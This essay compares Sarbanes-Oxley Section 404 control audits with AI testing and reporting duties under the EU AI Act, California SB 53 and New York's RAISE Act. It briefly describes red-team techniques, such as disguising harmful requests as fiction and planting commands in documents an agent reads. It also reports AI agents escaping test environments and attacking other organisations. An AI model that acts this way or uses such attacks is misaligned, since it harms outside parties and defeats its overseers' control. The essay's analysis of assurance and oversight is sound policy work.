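# Whether mandated AI assurance produces safety or compliance theatre: the evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404

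## Section 404, mandated AI testing and what would count as theatre

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a United States securities law, requires public companies to check every year whether the procedures behind their accounts work. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to publish their own assessment. Section 404(b) requires larger companies to also have an outside auditor test those procedures and give a second assessment. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, and the first reports covered financial years ending in late 2004. Accountants, economists and politicians have argued since then over whether the requirement makes accounts more honest or only adds paperwork.

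A similar argument has started over artificial intelligence. Some legislatures now require developers of the most capable models to test them or to report on their risks, and proposals for stricter outside checks are openly modelled in part on financial auditing. Sceptics fear that such rules will produce compliance theatre, meaning assurance that satisfies the rule but neither reveals nor reduces the failures legislators wrote it to address. This charge is easy to make and hard to refute unless it is made more specific. Section 404 has been in force long enough, and its results are public enough, to test it.

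### Enron, WorldCom and the Act

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after investors learned that it had kept large debts out of its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts while also selling Enron consulting work. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that a federal jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice on 15 June 2002 and that the firm had stopped auditing by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

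The conflict of interest was known before Enron. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates US securities markets, had tried in 2000 to limit the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Congress rebuffed him, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. Support for reform was modest even after Enron, and the Society judges that a milder House bill would probably have prevailed had the scandals stopped there. Then the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. The stock market was falling and elections were months away. The Senate approved the final text of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0 on 25 July, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote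 572* (2002), and President George W. Bush signed it five days later.

A law passed that fast, under that much public anger, serves partly to show that somebody has acted. That is some reason to suspect theatre before looking at the evidence, but it is not enough to establish it.

### What 404(a) and 404(b) demand, and of whom

Section 404(a), as set out in the US Code's *Management assessment of internal controls* (2020), requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate controls and to assess whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment as part of the audit engagement. The governing standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, also requires the auditor to gather evidence and give its own opinion on the controls.

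The 2002 Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit under the SEC, which approves its rules, standards and budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, lists the board's four duties in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025): it registers the firms that audit public companies, writes the standards for their audits, inspects their work, and investigates and punishes violations. The Act therefore created checks on both the companies and their auditors.

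All public companies owe the management assessment. The auditor's attestation has applied since 2004 to companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, an amount known as the public float. Smaller companies were due to follow, but the SEC postponed their start date several times. Three exemptions then fixed the boundary:

- 2010: the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million.
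- 2012: the JOBS Act exempted newly listed "emerging growth companies" for up to five years.
- 2020: the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and a public float under $700 million.

The revenue ceiling for an emerging growth company was initially $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012), and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $1.235 billion. The 2020 change was meant for firms such as biotechnology companies, which can have a high market value for years before they sell anything. GAO traces the legislative exemptions to worries about cost, managers' readiness, and companies avoiding the stock market. The SEC made a further proposal on the subject in 2026.

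The auditor of an exempt company must still understand the company's controls, judge their design, and tell management and the board's audit committee in writing about any serious flaw it notices. It does not have to test whether the controls work in practice or give a public opinion on them. Comparisons between exempt and covered companies therefore measure the effect of a deeper and more public check, and they understate the effect of removing outside scrutiny altogether.

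### Controls that fail

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the US auditing profession, gives everyday examples. A preventive control bars the employee who initiates a payment from also signing the cheque, while a detective control later compares the company's cash records with the bank's.

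Suppose a company requires a clerk to match each invoice to a delivery receipt before it pays a supplier. In a busy December, the clerk starts approving invoices without checking for receipts. The company pays for goods that never arrived and records them as stock. The monthly comparison with the bank doesn't catch the error, because the bank and the company agree on how much money left the account. A careful stock count might catch it. The PCAOB calls this a deficiency in operation, because the rule was sound but the clerk did not follow it. If the company had never required receipts, the deficiency would be in design.

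The flaw is a material weakness if, alone or combined with others, it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is an error or fraud in published accounts, and it is material if it is big enough to matter to someone relying on them. A single material weakness rules out a verdict of "effective". A flaw one grade less serious, called a significant deficiency, is reported to the audit committee but need not be made public.

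A material weakness is defined by what could go wrong, so a company can have one even if every figure in its accounts is correct. The careless clerk may happen to have received only correct invoices. A restatement is a later public correction of accounts that were wrong, and it is the closest thing accounting has to proof that the controls missed an error.

Auditors do not promise that controls will catch everything. The PCAOB warns that collusion or management override can defeat them, and it tells auditors to look at controls against override in particular. At WorldCom, one of the scandals behind the Act, senior finance staff ordered the false entries, so a diligent receipts clerk would have made no difference. If Section 404 improved only the controls over clerks, it could succeed by its own measures and still miss the kind of fraud that led Congress to pass it.

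Such a check is a form of assurance, an examination of a company's claims or systems that gives others grounds to rely on them. A common form in AI is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its faults before others do. They might disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel, or hide a malicious command in a document that an AI agent will read. Red-teaming tests a system's safeguards directly instead of reviewing records of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for both kinds of check. It proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential material verify the safety and security claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The auditors would examine how those companies make decisions as well as how their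 models behave.

### Making the charge of theatre testable

The best-known account of checking as ritual comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) traced the spread of audits into medicine, teaching and environmental management to political demands for accountability, and argued that those demands are hard to reconcile with what audits can deliver. On this view, an audit can keep reassuring people whether or not it produces knowledge. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) summarises the thesis that organisations adapt to audits by building records and reporting lines so that an inspector will have something to inspect, and the complaint from critics that attention drifts from the goal to the procedure.

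This argument is plausible, but it cannot show that any particular audit regime is at fault. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges the complaint that the book tended to "sample on the dependent variable" by picking cases where auditing had already gone wrong. The 2019 article also concedes that auditing is not inherently harmful. A value such as safety may have no practical effect on an organisation until somebody has to keep records about it.

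The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two gaps. The first is between policy and practice, as when a company has a rule about delivery receipts and nobody follows it. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call this the "classic" notion of decoupling. The second is between means and ends, as when everybody follows the rule and the files are complete, but the accounts are no more reliable than before. Bromley and Powell think the second gap has become the more common and consequential of the two, and they expect it where nobody can easily see how an activity relates to its purpose. They name three symptoms: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from the core goal.

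An inspector can close the gap between policy and practice by enforcing a rule more strictly, but this does not make an ineffective rule work. It may make matters worse, because the rules easiest to enforce are uniform and concrete, and a poorly understood problem may need something more flexible. A finding that companies comply with Section 404 is therefore weak evidence about whether it is theatre. The evidence has to show whether someone finds failures, companies report and repair them, and harm falls as a result.

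| Link | What one would observe if the mandate worked | What one would observe if it were theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Tests turn up weaknesses before an error exposes them, and auditors find some that managers missed | Weaknesses come to light mainly after an error has surfaced by another route |
| Report | Companies that later restate had usually warned of weak controls | Companies that later restate had usually declared their controls effective |
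| Repair | A later test confirms the repair, and the weakness stays away | Companies announce new policies and training, and the same weakness returns |
| Reduce harm | Misstatements and fraud fall at covered companies relative to similar exempt ones | Covered and exempt companies follow the same path, and only their costs differ |

The whole process can achieve little even when each step looks respectable, because some weaknesses are lost at every step. To use invented figures, if auditors found half of all weaknesses, companies published half of those, and half of the published weaknesses were repaired, only one weakness in eight would be found, published and repaired. That fraction leaves out the weaknesses that companies repair quietly without publishing them.

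Some observations are consistent with both safety and theatre. A low count of reported weaknesses could mean that controls are good, that auditors did not look hard, or that companies and auditors classified serious flaws as significant deficiencies, which stay private. It could also mean that the mandate worked by deterrence, since companies may fix their controls before the audit and leave nothing for the auditor to find. Only later events can distinguish these explanations. If restatements repeatedly follow clean reports, good controls do not explain the low count.

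Testing the last link requires a comparison group, because restatements could fall after 2004 for other reasons, such as better accounting software or fear after the scandals. A raw comparison of covered and exempt companies isn't enough, because exempt companies are mostly smaller. The Center for Audit Quality itself points out that a small company may lack the staff to divide duties properly, so some of the difference between the two groups' accounts would exist even without any auditor.

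A mandate can also partly fail without being theatre. If companies report their weaknesses honestly but don't fix them, investors have still learned something they can act on, even though the accounts are no better. A mandate is theatre in the strict sense only if it neither reveals weaknesses nor leads companies to reduce them.

In AI testing, the corresponding observations would be that testers find a way around a safeguard before outsiders do, the developer discloses it, new attacks fail after the repair, and fewer people are harmed. The attacks have to be new because a developer can block the exact wording that exposed a fault without fixing the fault.

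### Discipline or checklists

Supporters of Section 404 expect outside checks to discipline companies. Opening a public roundtable with the PCAOB, the SEC (2006) said the section had "great potential" to improve the accuracy of financial reporting. The Center for Audit Quality says that managers take more care over their controls when they must assess them and publish the result, and that independent auditors expose problems before they grow into material weaknesses and restatements. The centre's members sell these audits, so its claim needs independent evidence, but their interest doesn't show that the claim is wrong. If supporters are right, companies whose controls are audited under 404(b) should do better than similar companies that only assess themselves under 404(a).

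Opponents of such mandates expect them to produce checklists. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) called a reassessment of Section 404(b) overdue and said that the aim should be to restore "the primacy of accurate financial reporting". This implies that effort put into controls has displaced the accuracy they exist to secure, not that companies ignore the rules or that investors need less protection. If controls have displaced accuracy, documentation and fees should rise with little change in misstatements, and exempting a company from 404(b) should do investors little harm.

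Both expectations appear in the AI debate, sometimes in the same document. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. They also warn that audits of AI developers could decline into a "checkbox exercise", and recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB to prevent this.

### What the comparison can bear

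NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of the US Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, calls the financial system "an obvious referent" for AI assurance. It includes a proposal from public comments that closely copies Section 404. Public companies working in AI would assess their internal controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would attest to the assessment. Section 404's record is therefore relevant to judging the proposal.

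The exemptions make the question unusually answerable. Companies on either side of $75 million in public float face the same accounting rules and the same duty to assess themselves, but differ in whether an auditor must test their controls. Congress and the SEC moved the boundary in 2010, 2012 and 2020, and companies cross it as they grow. Researchers can therefore compare roughly similar companies with and without the audit requirement, a comparison critics found missing from Power's book. Restatements are also public, so outsiders can sometimes see that an auditor's clean opinion was wrong.

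The comparison is also weakest on that last advantage. Accounts are judged against settled rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, defines what counts as an expense and what counts as an investment, so once WorldCom's running costs turned up among its investments, nobody had to debate whether they belonged there. Some accounting questions have a range of acceptable answers, and the Center for Audit Quality lists expected losses on loans and the value of rarely traded securities among them. But a company whose figures fall outside that range has to correct them.

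AI safety has no equivalent. No recognised body has settled how often a model may comply with a disguised request before it counts as unsafe, or which harms a developer must prevent and which are the user's responsibility. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of models as nascent, and report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that uses confidential information. AI safety also has nothing like a restatement. When a model that passed its tests later causes harm, no rule requires the developer to publish a corrected result in a form that researchers could count, so the best measure of the second and fourth links of the chain is missing.

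AI test results also become outdated sooner. A Section 404 audit assesses controls as of a single date, the end of the financial year, and the auditor must warn readers that controls can deteriorate afterwards. Developers adjust AI systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a sound conclusion about such a system may become misleading within days or weeks.

These differences make evidence that Section 404 became a ritual more informative about mandated AI testing than evidence that it worked. Bromley and Powell expect practices to drift from their goals where the connection between the two is hard to see, and it is harder to see in AI safety than in bookkeeping. If Section 404 became a ritual despite accounting's clear rules and public corrections, that would be a bad sign for AI testing. Evidence that it worked would be weaker encouragement, because the accounting rules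 might be partly responsible.

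## What AI laws require companies to test and report

The main AI laws leave most of the testing to the company that develops the product. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test their own models by attacking them and document the results. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government briefly required companies to hand over red-team results, but President Donald Trump ended that requirement in January 2025.

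Legislators mostly identify frontier developers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher. The EU also regulates "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their intended use, regardless of how much computing went into them.

| Regime | Who is covered | What is tested or assessed | Who tests | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
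|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ operations | The model, including by adversarial testing | The developer, or outsiders it chooses | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, July 2025) | Developers of those models that sign | The model, for each systemic risk | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public | None of its own |
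| EU AI Act, high-risk systems under self-assessment (from December 2027) | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring | Quality management, documentation and design | The provider | Regulators on request; the public sees a database entry | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems under outside assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of some biometric systems and some regulated products | The same requirements | An approved private assessor | The provider and regulators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
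| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | The developer | The public sees a plan and summaries; a state office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | The developer | The public sees a plan; a state office receives incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
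| US executive order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | The model, by red-teaming | The developer | The federal government | None in the order |

### The European duty to attack one's own model

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* comes closest to a general legal duty to red-team. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that their harms could spread across the European market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers concerned, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

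Developers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also secure the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

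Article 55 does not define a passing test result. It sets no minimum number of attacks that testers must try and no success rate for those attacks above which a developer must withhold a model. If testers extract part of a recipe for a toxin, the developer has to decide for itself whether that is a systemic risk and how much repair is enough.

The article also doesn't require an outside tester. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says developers may meet the duty "through internal or independent external testing". The results go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, so customers and researchers cannot count the failures that testers found. Under Section 404, by contrast, a company must disclose any material weakness in its annual report.

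### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out more detailed expectations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until Europe's standards bodies publish a formal standard, and a developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

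Signing the Code protects a company less than following a formal standard would. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble says the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has complied. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

Unlike Article 55, the Code requires outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators are to receive the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, as well as versions with the fewest safeguards. Those versions matter because if a model refuses every request, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards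 are blocking that ability.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, and comparable benchmark scores count as evidence of this. The second is when it cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, which could happen often because qualified evaluators are scarce. Section 404(b) has no equivalent exception, so a company subject to it that cannot find an auditor cannot file a compliant annual report.

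The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. These reports are the nearest European equivalent to a financial restatement, since they record a failure that has already happened. Signatories send them to the AI Office, not to the public.

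### High-risk systems and the two meanings of "internal control"

The Act's high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, most of them far removed from frontier AI. These include uses in hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts, and as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the product category by excluding components that only assist users or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

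For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. Article 43 prescribes a procedure "based on internal control", which, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is a private assessor that a national authority has approved. The AI Act uses "internal control" to mean a company checking its own compliance, whereas under Section 404 internal controls are what managers and auditors test.

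*Annex VI* sets out the procedure. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

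The company then signs a declaration that the software conforms. Other articles of the Act require the company to test the software and make it robust, so the procedure involves more than paperwork. But the company does the final check itself, by comparing its own records with the requirements and with other records. If the documentation describes thorough tests that somebody ran badly, the three steps might not expose the problem.

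The law requires outside assessment in fewer cases. According to the Omnibus preamble, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves an outside assessor. Even their providers can assess themselves if they have fully applied recognised standards. When outside assessment is needed, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then to monitor the quality system.

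Providers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure that existing product law requires. The Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following recognised standards, the manufacturer can still do so as long as standards or official specifications also cover all the AI requirements. When a high-risk system runs on its provider's own general-purpose model and needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but delegates the work to notified bodies.

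None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules will not cover a system already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The preamble gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Section 404(b) applied to larger companies first, but Europe has no early group of high-risk providers whose results could inform the rest.

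Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also prohibited providers from offering a system that foreseeably generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. Compliance with this rule depends on whether the safeguards work, so good paperwork is no defence if users can easily get round them. According to the preamble, red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material can be lawful, even though the tests may produce material that is otherwise illegal.

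### What the AI Office has enforced so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new team at 38 people. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which is important because when test results are secret, an employee may be the only person who can report a bad one.

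The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were general inquiries, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties.

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. It asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes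 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission had only requested information, but that it could open formal investigations that month or in January.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a model's first release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could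 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The dispute matters for mandated testing in general because a duty to test before release has little force if the law does not apply to a model until its release. In these cases, the harm happened during the tests themselves. Financial auditing has no real parallel, because sampling invoices does not put other companies' computers at risk.

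### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires each large developer to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of danger triggers extra safeguards, how it protects unreleased models and how it will respond to incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

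When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

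Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This duty covers models that are not yet on sale, whereas it is disputed whether the European law does. The statute keeps individual incident reports out of public records and requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Outsiders will therefore be able to see roughly how many incidents occur, but not which developers had incidents after making reassuring assessments.

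Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. New York does not require an outside audit of frontier developers either.

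One document can meet much of what several of these laws require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample plan for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on SB 53 and the companies' existing policies. A shared template saves effort and makes plans easier to compare. But because any developer can start from the same template, a well-organised plan is poor evidence of careful practice.

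### The federal position

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the federal government how they protected those models and share the results of red-team tests. The order did not specify how much testing a developer had to do, so it mainly let officials see the results of tests that companies designed themselves. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finalised the rule. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months and left no public record showing whether it made models safer.

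Much of the federal argument since then has been about whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for legislation to pre-empt them. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid unless a court or Congress overrides them.

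The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers could not release a covered system without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. This is stricter than Section 404(b), under which the company chooses and pays a private auditor.

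### Which duties resemble 404(a) and which resemble 404(b)

Most of the testing duties resemble Section 404(a) because the company judges itself. This is true of adversarial testing under Article 55, self-assessment for high-risk systems, and the catastrophic risk assessments in California and New York. The duties differ in what outsiders learn. Section 404(a) requires managers to publish a verdict on whether their controls are effective, which investors can later compare with events. A European provider of hiring software will also have to sign a declaration that its system complies. But Article 55 requires no public verdict on a frontier model, and the American state laws require summaries without setting a standard that the model must meet.

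The clearest counterpart to 404(b) is assessment by a notified body. It is stricter in one respect, because a provider that needs a notified body's certificate cannot lawfully sell its system without one, whereas a company can go on trading after its auditor finds its controls ineffective. These assessments have not started and will cover only some biometric systems and regulated products. New York City already requires independent bias audits of some hiring software, but that local rule has a much narrower purpose.

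The Code's outside evaluators are partly comparable to 404(b) auditors. They may get deep access, but the developer volunteers for the arrangement and can be released from it under two exceptions, and the evaluators do not have to give the public an opinion. They also examine a model, whereas a 404(b) auditor examines the company's procedures. Brundage and colleagues rank possible AI audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. At that level, assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

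California and New York require developers to publish a safety plan, or framework, which neither half of Section 404 requires. In California, a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue over false statements about compliance. But developers largely choose the commitments the state will judge them against, and a vague plan is easier to honour than a precise one.

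Under these laws, a frontier developer is therefore most like a small public company exempt from 404(b). The developer's rules are looser in one way, because the exempt company still has an outside auditor who must warn its audit committee about serious flaws. The Section 404 evidence most relevant to current AI law is how well companies find and disclose their own weaknesses when no auditor tests their controls. Evidence on the difference an auditor makes is relevant to proposals for stricter laws.

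## How internal control audits and AI red-team tests search for failures

Control auditors look for failures by testing whether a company's existing controls work, while red-teamers start with a harm and look for any way to cause it. This difference affects which failures each can find and how much reassurance anyone should take when they find none.

### A control audit, step by step

At a company that sells software on annual contracts, a finance manager might check each revenue entry against the signed contract and approve it before it goes into the accounts. An auditor following the PCAOB's AS 2201 would start with the accounts as a whole and work down to this control.

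The auditor first decides which accounts could contain a material misstatement. Revenue easily qualifies because it is large and managers have reasons to inflate it. The auditor then asks "what could go wrong?" within that account. For example, a salesperson who is short of an annual target might record a contract in December that the customer does not sign until January, which puts a genuine sale in the wrong year.

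To see where that could happen, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, following one contract from the first paperwork to the ledger with the same documents and software the staff use. The auditor questions people at each stage and should ask about more than that contract. For example, asking who approves entries when the manager is on holiday might reveal that the sales team does, which the written procedure would not mention.

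The auditor then chooses which controls to test. The auditor doesn't have to test all of them, or test two that guard against the same error. If the manager's approval would be enough to stop the December trick, the auditor can concentrate on that.

Auditors test both the design and the operation of the approval. To test its design, they check whether it would work if a competent person carried it out as prescribed. It would not work if the manager never saw the date of the customer's signature. To test its operation, they check whether the manager actually carries it out that way. AS 2201 ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff (which is never enough by itself), watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again.

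The standard does not set a sample size, so suppose the auditor draws 25 of the year's entries. All 25 approval forms might be signed. But if the auditor repeats the manager's comparison, he or she might find that two of those entries, both from the last week of December, had no signed contract. The audit can become box-ticking if the auditor checks only the signatures, which are quick to check but weak evidence that the manager read anything.

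The auditor must then grade the flaw by how likely it is to let a misstatement through and how large the misstatement could be. Two exceptions do not necessarily make a control ineffective, since under the standard an effective control may sometimes fail. But if a quarter of the year's contracts arrive in late December, these two point to a material weakness. If someone else rechecks all the December contracts in January carefully enough to catch a material error, the auditor might lower the grade to a significant deficiency, or to an ordinary deficiency that only managers need to hear about.

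Finally, the auditor gives one opinion on the company's controls as a whole, and a single material weakness makes that opinion adverse. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion, so a company cannot get a clean report by denying the auditor access to its revenue contracts.

### What companies disclosed first

*The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) examines 493 material weaknesses that 261 companies disclosed between August 2002 and November 2004. Section 404 had not yet taken effect, but Section 302 of the same Act already required executives to report their conclusions about their companies' controls.

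| Type of weakness | Number | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Particular accounts | 119 | Errors in stock, or in money owed to or by the company |
| Training | 82 | Too few staff who understand the accounting rules |
| Closing the books and accounting policies | 68 | Poor procedures for preparing the accounts at the end of a period |
| Revenue recognition | 55 | Sales recorded at the wrong time |
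| Separation of duties | 45 | One person both authorises and makes a payment |
| Reconciliation | 45 | Nobody properly compares one set of records with another |
| Subsidiaries | 35 | Trouble in one division, such as Baxter International's in Brazil |
| Senior management | 23 | A lax attitude to controls at the top |
| Technology | 14 | Faults in accounting systems |
| No detail given | 7 | |

Most of these problems result from a shortage of accountants or of their time. Companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex. But 27% of revenue weaknesses were at the largest fifth of the companies and only 2% at the smallest fifth. Ge and McVay suggest that larger companies may face more pressure to manage their earnings and so leave themselves latitude in how they record sales.

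Only 23 of the 493 weaknesses concerned senior management, although senior managers were central to the scandals that led to the Act. Such weaknesses may be rare, or they may go unreported because the executives who would have to report them are the people at fault. Symbol Technologies, a maker of electronic equipment, told investors that recording its revenue required "substantial manual intervention". The SEC later described Symbol as "obsessed with meeting financial projections" and said it had pushed surplus goods onto distributors to raise its sales figures. The weakness Symbol disclosed was real, but investors could not have guessed the scheme from it.

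The first reports under Section 404 suggest that many weaknesses were found because a number was wrong, rather than because somebody tested a control and saw that it could fail. Scarborough and Taylor, an SEC accountant and an accounting professor, reviewed the weaknesses that companies reported in the first two years. Among companies with ineffective controls, 50% in the first year and 88% in the second cited large or numerous year-end corrections, the kind an auditor makes after finding wrong figures. In both years about 45% cited a restatement or a warning not to rely on earlier accounts. However, the counts do not show whether the wrong number or the control weakness was found first, and auditors following AS 2201 treat a restatement as a sign of a material weakness.

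### The box-ticking complaint and the 2007 standard

Before the Act, companies rarely published reports on their controls, and reports with an auditor's attestation were rarer still. Enron had both in the late 1990s and in 2000, as Palmrose (2010) points out in *Balancing the Costs and Benefits of Auditing and Financial Reporting Regulation Post-SOX*. One case under older rules proves little about Section 404, but it shows that an auditor can report favourably on a company's controls despite enormous fraud.

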